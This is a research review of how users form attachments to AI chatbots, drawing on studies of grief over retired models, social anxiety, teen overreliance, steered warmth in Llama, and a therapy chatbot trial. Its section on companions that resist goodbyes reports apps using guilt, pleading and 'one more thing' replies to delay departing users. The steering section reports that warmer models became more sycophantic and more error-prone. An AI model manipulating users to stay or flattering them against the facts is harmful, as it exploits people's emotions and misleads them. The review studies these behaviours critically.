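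Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the same hashtag until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and identified 22,879 that contained an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
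| Style or quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11% |

Trust or a relationship was the most common single reason, but it appeared in only about 15% of the posts clear enough to classify. A post could count under two reasons. A small group also wrote much of the material. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, averaging four and ten posts per account, respectively. We can't tell from either study what proportion of GPT-4o's users grieved.

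Unlike a dead person, a lost chatbot can return if the company restores it, as happened with both Replika and GPT-4o. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum post summarizing research from the MIT Media Lab, reports that when a loss seems reversible, users may get stuck trying to restore the old personality. Anxious mourners search for the person they lost in a similar way, but these users sometimes succeed. We might expect anxiously attached users to take such changes hardest, since a companion that suddenly turns cold confirms what they fear from people. But these studies of posts didn't measure attachment, and De Freitas told Boles that he doesn't know how much of the reaction comes from users' own characteristics, such as having few offline friends.

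The two kinds of grief can also compound. If a woman has spent six months talking to a simulation of her mother, a model update that changes its voice could feel like losing her mother again.

### Social anxiety and an audience that doesn't judge

Social anxiety is a persistent fear of being judged badly by others, and may make someone dread a work lunch. It differs from attachment anxiety, which is a fear of being abandoned by someone close, and may make someone worry when a partner hasn't texted. A person can have either one without the other.

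A chatbot suits someone who fears judgment because it doesn't gossip or look bored, and the user can take ten minutes over a reply or leave without explanation. Shen, Liu and Yan surveyed 395 adult chatbot users in China for *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (2026) and found that social anxiety correlated with dependence on chatbots at .62. That is higher than most correlations with attachment anxiety in earlier studies. However, their dependence scale covers reliance on chatbots for information and everyday decisions as well as emotional support. They warn that a high score means heavy reliance, which isn't necessarily harmful.

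They also found that support from family and friends slightly weakened the link between social anxiety and dependence. Their estimates imply that each extra point of social anxiety went with about 0.56 more points of dependence among people with little support (one standard deviation below average) and 0.42 among people with a lot (one above). Adding this difference to the model explained only another 0.7% of the variation in dependence. The small effect makes sense if fear of judgment is the problem, because kind friends don't help much with questions people are too embarrassed to ask them.

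The Italian study *Theory of Mind and Social Anxiety in Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots* (Suriano, Fabio and Plebe, 2025) surveyed 286 people aged 18 to 35 who used ChatGPT at least weekly. It measured social anxiety with the same six-question scale as Shen and colleagues, but asked about affection for ChatGPT instead of reliance on it. The correlation between social anxiety and affection was only .03, and with 286 people the true value is unlikely to be above about .14. The comparison between the two studies is rough because their countries and samples differ, but the simplest interpretation is that socially anxious people rely on chatbots because they feel safe asking them things, without necessarily becoming fond of them.

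Whether this reliance does harm probably depends on what it replaces. Someone who rehearses a phone call with a chatbot and then makes the call practises something they fear, while someone who has the chatbot write an email to avoid calling doesn't find out how the call would have gone. Shen and colleagues found that more dependent people were slightly less resilient, even at the same level of social anxiety, but they surveyed people only once and couldn't distinguish these two uses.

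Social anxiety and attachment anxiety may compound each other in a person who needs reassurance but is too embarrassed to ask for it. A chatbot removes the embarrassment, so this person may ask it for reassurance far more often than they would ask a friend. This is a guess, because neither of the two studies measured attachment style.

### Autistic traits

Suriano and colleagues mainly studied autistic traits, such as difficulty with small talk or close attention to detail, which vary across the whole population. People with more of these traits were slightly more attached to ChatGPT (r = .18, or about 3% of the variation in attachment). The proposed explanation is that chatbot conversation is more predictable and involves no facial expressions to interpret.

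To test this, participants looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose the emotion each one showed. Those who did worse were somewhat more attached to ChatGPT, and their difficulty reading emotions accounted for roughly 30% of the link between autistic traits and attachment. The sample came from the general public, so the result may not apply to people with an autism diagnosis. The paper also reports a lowest total attachment score of 9, but the questionnaire has 12 statements scored from 1 to 7, so the lowest possible total is 12.

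### Teenagers and companion apps

Teenagers are still learning to turn to friends instead of parents for comfort, so a companion app can become part of their lives before they have had much practice relying on friends.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examines 318 posts in a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts date from January 2023 to April 2025, before Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. The researchers looked for six signs of behavioral addiction, including conflict, withdrawal and relapse, and recorded why the teenagers had started using the chatbots. The table shows some of the results.

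| What the teenager described | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Frustration at their own use | 18.9% |
| Feeling attached to the bots | 13.5% |
| Putting the app before everything else | 12.6% |
| Using it to cope with stress or escape problems | 12.3% |
| Losing relationships or becoming more isolated | 7.6% |
| Being upset by updates | 6.9% |
| Quitting and then going back | 4.7% |
| Needing more and more time on it | 1.6% |

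Some of these accounts describe problematic use as well as emotional dependence. One teenager skipped classes to use the app, and another recorded 89 hours of screen time in a week. Others had started using it for fun, to write stories or talk to a favorite film character, and found months later that they couldn't stop. Teenagers often cut down because they recognized the harm or became busier offline. Some also left because of restrictions on the platform.

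Namvarpour and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", so the percentages describe teenagers who already thought they had a problem and don't show how common overreliance is among teenagers in general. The figures may understate what these teenagers experienced, because someone who writes a short post about losing sleep may not mention that they have also quit twice.

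Some of the labels are debatable too. The researchers count distress at updates as withdrawal, but a boy who cries because the company deleted a character he had talked to for months may be grieving, much as adult Replika users did. The difference affects how to help him, because withdrawal should pass if he stays off the app, while a grieving boy may need someone to take his loss seriously.

Several teenagers had created bots to stand in for parents. One described a "green flag father", and another said that talking to parental characters brought stability because their own parents seemed to dislike them. Youth and insecure attachment probably do compound each other here. An adult with cold parents can look for warmth from friends or a partner, but a fourteen-year-old still lives with and depends on those parents. The study didn't measure attachment, and these posts give only the teenager's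 side.

### Lasting traits and temporary states

These vulnerabilities differ in how long they last. Autistic traits are lifelong, and attachment anxiety and untreated social anxiety often persist for years. Adolescence is temporary, and acute grief subsides for most people within months. A securely attached woman surveyed three weeks after her mother's funeral may report relying on a chatbot as heavily as a man who has feared abandonment all his life, but her reliance is much more likely to fade.

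Traits and states can also combine. A study could test this by adding one term to the regression described earlier:

reliance = constant + b₁ × attachment anxiety + b₂ × recent loss + b₃ × (attachment anxiety × recent loss) + error

"Recent loss" is 1 for someone bereaved in, say, the past six months and 0 for everyone else. If b₃ is zero, a death increases reliance by the same amount in everyone, whereas a positive b₃ means it increases reliance more in anxious people. The same equation would work for a breakup or the withdrawal of a favorite model. None of the studies described here estimated b₃.

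Even that wouldn't show how long the reliance lasts, and attachment may matter most there. Researchers would have to follow bereaved chatbot users for a year or more to find out. If grief alone drives their use, it should decline as their yearning does. If some people still use chatbots heavily after the yearning has eased, and they were anxious about other relationships long before the death, then bereavement probably explains only why they started.

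## How much does a model's behaviour create attachment?

Researchers can randomly assign a chatbot's behavior, unlike a user's attachment style or bereavement. When people talked to a warmer version of the same model for a month, they liked it more, felt sadder when the conversations ended and became more interested in AI companionship. Most of these differences were about 10 points or less on 100-point scales, and the warmer versions did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

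### Making one model warmer or colder

The best evidence comes from two trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The trials used a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and varied how relationship-seeking it was, meaning how much it showed personality, feeling and personal interest to build a bond. Comparing Replika with ChatGPT wouldn't show the effect of this behaviour, because the two products differ in many other ways and attract different people.

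A language model turns the text it is processing into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength of the change in the model's behaviour. The trials used five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it joke, express feelings, talk about itself and show interest in the user, while negative values make it formal and impersonal.

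To find the vector, the researchers generated thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely. In a separate study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed warmer as λ rose and stayed about as coherent.

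Steering a model to be friendly takes more work than instructing it to be, but users can talk a model out of an instruction. When simulated users asked models to be less personal, the relationship-seeking scores of prompted models fell by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while those of strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25.

As well as making the model warmer, the vector makes it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy scores rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) similarly reports that five other models made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs after being retrained to sound warmer. Some of the effects in the trials may therefore come from sycophancy rather than warmth,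 and a developer who wanted to keep only one of the two would need to know which effects each one causes.

### A month of conversations

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 finished. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the dose, the topic (either personal and emotional matters or British policy debates), and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 people had only one session, and most answered further questions roughly a month later.

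The table compares people in the main trial who used the two warm versions with those who used the two cold ones. All outcomes use 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10 |
| Liking it | +7 |
| Separation distress | +6 |
| Interest in AI companionship in future | +6 |
| Finding it engaging | +5 |
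| Relying on it | +3 |
| Feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2 |
| Finding it helpful | 0 (not significant) |

The study measured separation distress with a single weekly statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Average agreement was in the 40s, so people leaned slightly towards disagreeing. Even people who used a cold version must have averaged around 40 or more, so most of the sadness was present without warmth, which added 6 points. Some of it may reflect regret that a paid and enjoyable study was ending, but this would apply to both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

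Warm versions also made AI assistants in general seem more conscious, by 11 points, which suggests that anthropomorphism depends partly on how the model behaves and not only on users' own tendencies. In the surveys by Heng and Zhang and by Liu and colleagues, people who saw chatbots as humanlike reported more problematic use or dependence.

Memory made little difference to most outcomes, though people could usually tell whether the model remembered them. Topic mattered more. People who discussed personal matters relied on the AI about 9 points more than those who discussed policy, a larger effect than warmth had. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither the assigned topic nor the voice mode affected emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The results may differ because Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance included acting on the AI's advice, and it is easier to act on advice about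 sleep than on an argument about health service reform.

### No lasting benefit

People felt slightly better (about 3 points) straight after talking to a warm version than a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups did not differ in emotional health (a combination of well-being, anxiety and depression) or social health (loneliness and social ties). The estimated effect of warmth was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13).

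These intervals are narrow enough that a benefit above about 0.13 standard deviations is unlikely. The Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano could reliably detect only effects more than three times that size. But everyone in Kirk and colleagues' comparison had a chatbot, so although it shows that warmth added nothing to their health, it doesn't show that talking to a chatbot had no effect.

People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to policy debates (0.09 standard deviations). The emotional conversations did not necessarily do harm. Compared with people in the single-session trial, the policy group had improved, while the emotional group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations take time away from more beneficial activities. That is plausible, but it relies on a comparison between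 two trials, and they did not randomly assign people to one or the other.

### The goodbye test

Questionnaires only measure what people say they feel, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. The pay was the same either way, so any time spent saying goodbye was unpaid.

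After a month of conversations, 44% of participants said goodbye to the chatbot, compared with 28% after a single session. Those who said goodbye had also reported more separation distress (66 points against 36). However, people who stick with a daily study for a month may be unusually conscientious or polite, and many people say goodbye to anyone they have been talking to.

Warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on this test. The rate of goodbyes was highest for the moderately warm version but also high for the coldest one. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious how such an impersonal system would handle a farewell. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others. The test therefore only partly supports the questionnaire results.

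### Moderate warmth has the largest effect

Attachment rose with warmth only up to a point. Liking, separation distress and interest in future companionship all increased from the cold versions to a peak at λ = 0.5, then fell at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. For example, users may like a chatbot that remembers what they said about their sister but be put off by one that describes its own childhood.

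The researchers also had 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 answer 100 prompts each and used GPT-4.1 to score how relationship-seeking the replies were. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a 10-point scale. The median 2025 model was equivalent to Llama steered at a λ of just under 0.3, a little over halfway from unsteered Llama to the peak.

That comparison is rough. Five doses can't locate a peak precisely, so the true one could be somewhat below or above 0.5. One reply to each prompt is also weak evidence of how a model behaves after weeks of conversation, when it may have picked up the user's tone. Still, the finding is a reason not to judge risk by how extreme a chatbot seems, since a companion that declares its love within minutes may create less attachment than a pleasant assistant that asks how the user's interview went.

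### Wanting without liking

Addiction researchers distinguish between "liking", the pleasure something gives, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but not always: a smoker may crave cigarettes but no longer enjoy them.

Kirk and colleagues found signs of a similar split between how engaging people found a model and how much separation distress they felt. After the first session, people rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Separation distress, however, rose by about 2 points a week overall, and slightly faster with warmer versions.

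The researchers then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month, measuring wanting by separation distress.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45% | 23% |
| Wanting fell | 13% | 19% |

Kirk and colleagues consider the 23% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less to be at risk of dependence. Wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 42%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 29% of people would show both (0.68 × 0.42). The actual share was lower, so wanting and liking still tended to move together.

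Separation distress is also a questionable measure of wanting, because most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI for good. Someone can be sad that a month-long routine is ending without having wanted the AI more each week. The classification also did not account for the size of the changes, so a person whose liking fell by a single point could count as at risk.

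The difference between the warm and cold versions is more informative, because the researchers assigned them at random. They express it as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one extra person to be harmed. Suppose that 21% of people with a cold version show the pattern. Their odds are 0.21/0.79, or 0.266. The odds ratio for warm versions is 1.32, so the calculation is

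0.266 × 1.32 = 0.351

0.351 / (1 + 0.351) ≈ 0.260

The share rises from 21% to about 26%, or one extra person for every 20 who use a warm version. The estimate is one extra person for every 12 when warm conversations about emotional topics are compared with cold ones about policy.

By this calculation, about four in five people who showed the pattern with a warm version would also have shown it with a cold one. "Harm" is also a strong word for the pattern, since warmth did not affect people's emotional or social health. One in 20 would still be a lot of people across millions of users, but nobody has yet followed such people long enough to learn whether they become dependent.

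### What users bring with them

Differences between users were often larger than the difference between warm and cold versions. Heavy users of AI reported about 11 points more separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, nearly twice the effect of warmth. They also reported about 20 points more interest in AI companionship. These comparisons were not randomized, so they don't show that heavy AI use caused the differences.

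The trials don't show whether anxiously attached people respond more strongly to a warm model, because Kirk and colleagues don't list attachment style among their measures. A short attachment questionnaire in the sign-up survey would have let them test this. Attachment theory suggests that anxious people would respond most to a model's expressions of affection, while avoidant people might prefer one of the cold versions.

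Kirk and colleagues did measure loneliness, as part of social health. People with poorer social health found the AI less engaging but were more interested in seeking AI companionship later. The researchers then tested whether any characteristic they had recorded changed the effect of having emotional conversations with a warm version. None of the 104 tests remained significant after correction for the number of tests. So lonelier people were more interested in AI companionship whichever version they had. But the trial could easily have missed a modest difference in how they responded to warmth, because detecting such a difference takes a much larger sample than detecting an average effect.

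Existing companion users may carry expectations from one chatbot to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of it moved closer to their views of their companions. The chatbot had not been designed to resemble anyone's companion, so some of the resemblance probably came from the users themselves. They may also have returned to their usual answers after filling in similar questionnaires several times.

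### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps can also influence users at particular moments, such as when someone tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said they were leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and checked each reply for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, pressure or a hint that the user would miss something.

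| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. The average falls to 31% when Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, is included.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that apps that earn money from engagement have a reason to delay users' departures, but their results fit this only loosely. Chai carried advertisements and still had the lowest rate of the five apps, well below Replika, which had none. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of those may have been written as possessive. The study can't establish whether the replies come from training, the developers' instructions or something else.

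De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
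| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in role-play) | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer, but the most effective one delayed them by less than 90 seconds on average. Few people seem to have stayed for pleasure. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and some people wrote back because they were angry. Among 250 people who answered one of the manipulative replies, about 43% were polite and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

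This is good evidence of manipulation but weak evidence of attachment. In a follow-up experiment, "one more thing" worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so a stranger could probably use it just as successfully. It might work differently on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, but the experiments didn't include relationships that long.

De Freitas thinks that pleas such as "I need you" exploit users' tendency to look after their companions. Leaving then means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems distressed. He predicts that such pleas will work better on more attached users. The experiment did not directly support this idea, since guilt did not explain why people stayed and the neediest plea was the least effective. But participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and people rarely feel responsible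 for someone they have just met, so the prediction still needs to be tested with long-term users. Anxiously attached users are especially worth studying, because they know what it is like to fear being left.

Needy replies could also drive customers away. When another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, "I need you" raised their average intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale. "One more thing" did not raise it. A company that tracked only engagement and complaints would therefore have reason to keep using "One more thing", the tactic that delays people most.

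### Why training can favor attachment

Developers can make a model relationship-seeking without intending to. After a model has learned to predict text, they usually train it further on people's preferences. Raters compare or score replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Kirk and colleagues point out that these ratings usually cover single interactions, which is when a relationship-seeking model appeals most.

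Their results show how this could mislead a developer. If a company tested a warm and a cold version of a model that were equally helpful, and raters talked to each version once, the warm one would score 11 points higher on engagement. After a month of use, it would score only 4 points higher. The company would conclude from the first test that users want a warmer model, and it would learn nothing about separation distress or health, because a rating of one conversation measures neither.

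Such training would tend to produce a model close to the version people liked best. That would not necessarily be the most effusive model possible, since people disliked too much warmth. In these trials, the best-liked version also produced the most attachment, so a developer could create attachment just by giving raters what they prefer.

The trials show that training on short-term ratings could make models more relationship-seeking, but not that it explains why they became so between 2023 and 2025. Kirk and colleagues did not test this directly by training a model on such ratings. Companies may also have chosen warmer personalities deliberately, or copied competitors whose chatbots were popular.

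Kirk and Summerfield argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that AI should balance people's immediate well-being against their long-term autonomy and protect their human relationships. Collecting feedback over a longer period would help only if developers rewarded the right outcome. Rewarding a model for bringing users back next month could make the problem worse, because interest in future AI companionship also peaked at moderate warmth. Developers would need to check how users are doing as well as whether they return.

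## Can insecurely attached users benefit from a chatbot?

Insecurely attached users can benefit, at least from a chatbot designed for therapy. In a trial with 977 distressed students, those who used one for 12 weeks ended up less anxious than those who attended group therapy or stayed on a waiting list. The advantage over the waiting list was larger among students who were lonely or insecurely attached, apparently because they used the chatbot more. Other researchers treat heavy use as a warning sign, and the trial can't show whether it was one here. There is hardly any evidence on whether chatbots make people less insecurely attached.

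### A trial with distressed students

In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) recruited Israeli university students who reported symptoms of anxiety or depression on a short screening questionnaire. They excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal, in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. They randomly assigned 329 students to a chatbot called Kai, 324 to group therapy and 324 to a waiting list.

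Kai runs inside WhatsApp or iMessage. It offers exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy and related treatments, with short routines every morning and evening. Users can also talk to it freely. Software scans their messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians review the flagged messages and can contact the user. The therapy groups, each with about 20 students and a psychologist, covered similar techniques in 12 weekly 90-minute sessions.

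The table shows average scores. "Anxiety symptoms" are general worry and nervousness, which are different from attachment anxiety.

| Outcome | Group | Before | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety symptoms (0–21) | Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| | Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| | Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |
| Depression (0–27) | Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | 6.52 |
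| | Group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | 8.04 |
| | Waiting list | 7.91 | 8.90 | 8.75 |
| Well-being (0–100) | Kai | 54.86 | 61.40 | 60.99 |
| | Group therapy | 52.39 | 53.10 | 52.95 |
| | Waiting list | 52.95 | 50.39 | 49.31 |

Over the 12 weeks, the change in anxiety symptoms was about 2.1 points better with Kai than in either of the other groups. More than half of that gap came from the other students getting worse. Symptoms fell by 0.91 points with Kai and rose by 1.16 on the waiting list. Kai also did better than the waiting list on depression and better than both groups on well-being, but it made no difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

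In an HCPLive interview, *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani pointed out that the trial took place during a prolonged period of stress in Israel. The stress could explain why the comparison groups got worse, and it suggests that Kai worked partly by protecting students from a decline. It doesn't explain the difference between the groups, since all three lived through the same period. Shoshani also warned against concluding that chatbots are better than therapy. The result is weak evidence for that, because the therapy in this trial had no effect on anxiety symptoms.

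The gap of 2.1 points is about 0.43 standard deviations. The meta-analysis *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found a similar average, 0.37, across 18 studies of adolescents and young adults, although their results varied widely.

The trial's results look more dramatic when measured by how many students fell below an anxiety score of 10, a common clinical cutoff. Among students who started at 10 or higher, 57% of Kai users ended below 10, compared with 10% in group therapy and 7% on the waiting list. But this measure counts a drop from 10 to 9 the same as a drop from 18 to 3.

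### Who benefited most

The students had also filled in a short version of the ECR-R and questionnaires about loneliness and social support. The table shows Kai's estimated benefit for anxiety symptoms, in points, for students who scored low and high on each.

| Characteristic | Benefit if low | Benefit if high |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment anxiety | 1.55 | 2.60 |
| Attachment avoidance | 1.99 | 2.41 |
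| Loneliness | 1.14 | 2.92 |
| Social support | 2.65 | 2.11 |

The figures 1.55 and 2.60 appear to be differences between the Kai and waiting-list groups, since their midpoint rounds to 2.08, the overall difference between those groups. Shoshani and colleagues call them reductions in anxiety, but they can't be, because symptoms among Kai users fell by only 0.91 on average.

Kai may therefore have calmed anxiously attached students more than others, or anxiously attached students without Kai may have fared especially badly. Attachment theory makes the second explanation plausible, since people high in attachment anxiety tend to stay focused on a threat. Either way, Kai helped anxiously attached students, and it helped students low in attachment anxiety by about a point less.

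The evidence is stronger for attachment anxiety (p = .004) than for avoidance (p = .04). The researchers tested four characteristics. A standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below .0125, and avoidance and social support don't meet that threshold. The researchers also tested each characteristic separately, so avoidant students may have benefited more just because many of them were also high in attachment anxiety. One of the published numbers for avoidance must be wrong, because the confidence interval for students low in avoidance (1.26 to 2.26) isn't centered on the estimate of 1.99.

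The researchers had predicted this pattern. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), lists the hypothesis that lonely and insecurely attached students would benefit more, particularly through reduced anxiety. The team registered the trial about a month after data collection began, but before any student could have completed the 12 weeks.

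Attachment made no significant difference to how well group therapy worked, and with Kai it mattered only for anxiety symptoms. Loneliness mattered more widely. Kai's benefit for well-being was 9.4 points among lonely students and 4.9 among the least lonely, whereas group therapy improved well-being less in lonely students than in others. Perhaps people who already feel left out find it hard to start in a room with 20 strangers.

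### Did they benefit because they used it more?

Students in the Kai group used the chatbot on average three days a week, for a total of about 82 minutes, and 61% were still active in the last week. The 51 loneliest students spent about 124 minutes a week on it, twice as long as the 71 least lonely.

Shoshani and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. They combined loneliness, low social support, attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance into a single measure of vulnerability. More vulnerable students sent more messages (a standardized coefficient of 0.41), and students who sent more messages had larger falls in anxiety symptoms (−0.44). The indirect link is the product of the two:

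0.41 × (−0.44) ≈ −0.18

The total association between vulnerability and the change in symptoms was −0.22. Chatbot use accounted for most of this association, leaving a remainder close to zero.

This doesn't show that sending more messages made students feel better. The researchers randomly chose who got Kai, but the students decided how much to write. Students who found the first exercises helpful would probably continue and the others would probably stop, so feeling better could have led to heavier use. The researchers had registered their prediction that heavier users would improve more, but they devised this model after the trial and advise caution about it. The model's fit was also mediocre (one common index was 0.87, below the usual minimum of 0.90).

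The analysis combines four kinds of vulnerability, so it can't show how much attachment alone contributed. Wang and colleagues found that neither attachment anxiety nor avoidance was associated with how much people wrote to ChatGPT. Kai's users may have behaved differently from those ChatGPT users because they were all distressed and wanted help, or because Kai sent them reminders.

A better test would be to randomly vary how often Kai sends those reminders. If students who get more reminders write more and also improve more, using Kai probably helps.

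The students' relationship with Kai may matter, as well as how much time they spent using it. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, published three months earlier by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, appears to report on the same trial, with 995 students instead of 977 and nearly identical main results. In that paper, students who felt a stronger therapeutic alliance with Kai, meaning trust and a sense of being supported, used it more (0.31) and improved more (0.58). But according to the trial's ISRCTN entry, students were to rate Kai at the end of the 12 weeks, so some may have rated it highly because they already felt better.

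### When is heavy use a good sign?

Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent after a month. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively spent less time with other people. In the Kai trial, heavier users did better. The amount of use doesn't explain the difference, since Kai users averaged about 12 minutes a day, more than twice as long as the participants in Fang and colleagues' study. All three findings are correlations.

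The studies also measured different outcomes, and a person can improve on one while getting worse on another. A student might become calmer with Kai but unable to calm down without it. The published measures don't include emotional dependence or problematic use, so the trial can't rule this out. About 76% of Kai users wanted to keep using it afterward, which could equally mean that they depended on it or that they found it useful.

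Anxiously attached users gained more from Kai than others did, but surveys also link attachment anxiety to problematic use, which is some reason for concern about this group in particular.

How people use a chatbot probably matters more than how often they use it. Suppose two students each spend two hours a week with one. The first rehearses a class presentation she dreads, gives it, and writes to the chatbot less as the semester goes on. The second asks every night whether his girlfriend is about to leave him, and can't sleep until the chatbot tells him she isn't. Both feel better after each conversation, but the first student is using the chatbot as a secure base, while the second student's relief lasts only until the next evening, as we would expect from someone whose attachment system is hyperactivated.

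To tell such students apart, researchers would need to check whether they use the chatbot less as their symptoms ease, and what happens when it is unavailable for a week. Researchers should also ask what the students do between conversations, including whether they see other people more or less.

The Kai trial offers only hints. Kai users still had fewer anxiety symptoms three months after the program ended. If they had stopped using Kai by then, this would be good evidence that they could manage without it, but the paper doesn't report whether they had. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Kai users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. Some may have felt well enough not to need it, while others may have used Kai in place of help they did need.

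### How far the result extends

Kai differs from companion apps and general-purpose assistants in ways that probably matter. It teaches coping techniques, and clinicians step in when a user seems to be in danger. The trials by Kirk and colleagues found that making an ordinary model warmer brought no lasting benefit to emotional or social health, so the coping techniques may be what helped Kai's users. The trial by Shoshani and colleagues can't confirm this, because no group talked to a friendly chatbot that didn't teach such techniques. It also excluded people with severe mental illness, so its results don't cover them.

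Students reported their own symptoms and knew which group they were in, so disappointment at being on the waiting list or an expectation of improving with Kai may have influenced their answers. Only 64% answered the follow-up survey. The share was almost the same in all three groups, which makes a serious bias less likely, but the students who dropped out could still have fared differently. The attachment findings cover only the first 12 weeks, so they don't depend on the follow-up, but we also don't know whether insecure students kept their extra benefit.

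Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot, as HCPLive and Dolan note. As precautions, a research assistant with no ties to the company randomly assigned participants, and the data analysts didn't know which group was which. ISRCTN also lists the study as self-funded. Even so, a team with no stake in Kai should repeat the trial before clinicians rely on it, preferably with a measure of dependence.

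### Can a chatbot make someone more secure?

Feeling less anxious for a few months is different from becoming more securely attached. The Kai researchers may have data on this. In their protocol, Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), they planned to measure attachment and loneliness at the start and after three months. The published paper uses only the starting scores, so it doesn't show whether Kai made students more securely attached or made lonely students less lonely.

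Sag and Irias also measured attachment twice in *Companionship Without Commitment*, a student poster on a study at Florida State University. They tracked how long undergraduates spent with a chatbot over 21 days and repeated the attachment questionnaire on day 22, but they don't report whether attachment changed. Their analyses of loneliness and depression included only 26 people, so a modest change in attachment would have been hard to detect anyway.

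Other studies that track "attachment" over time measure people's bond with the chatbot, not their security with other people. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), for example, participants reported each week for five weeks whether they felt attached to their assigned AI.

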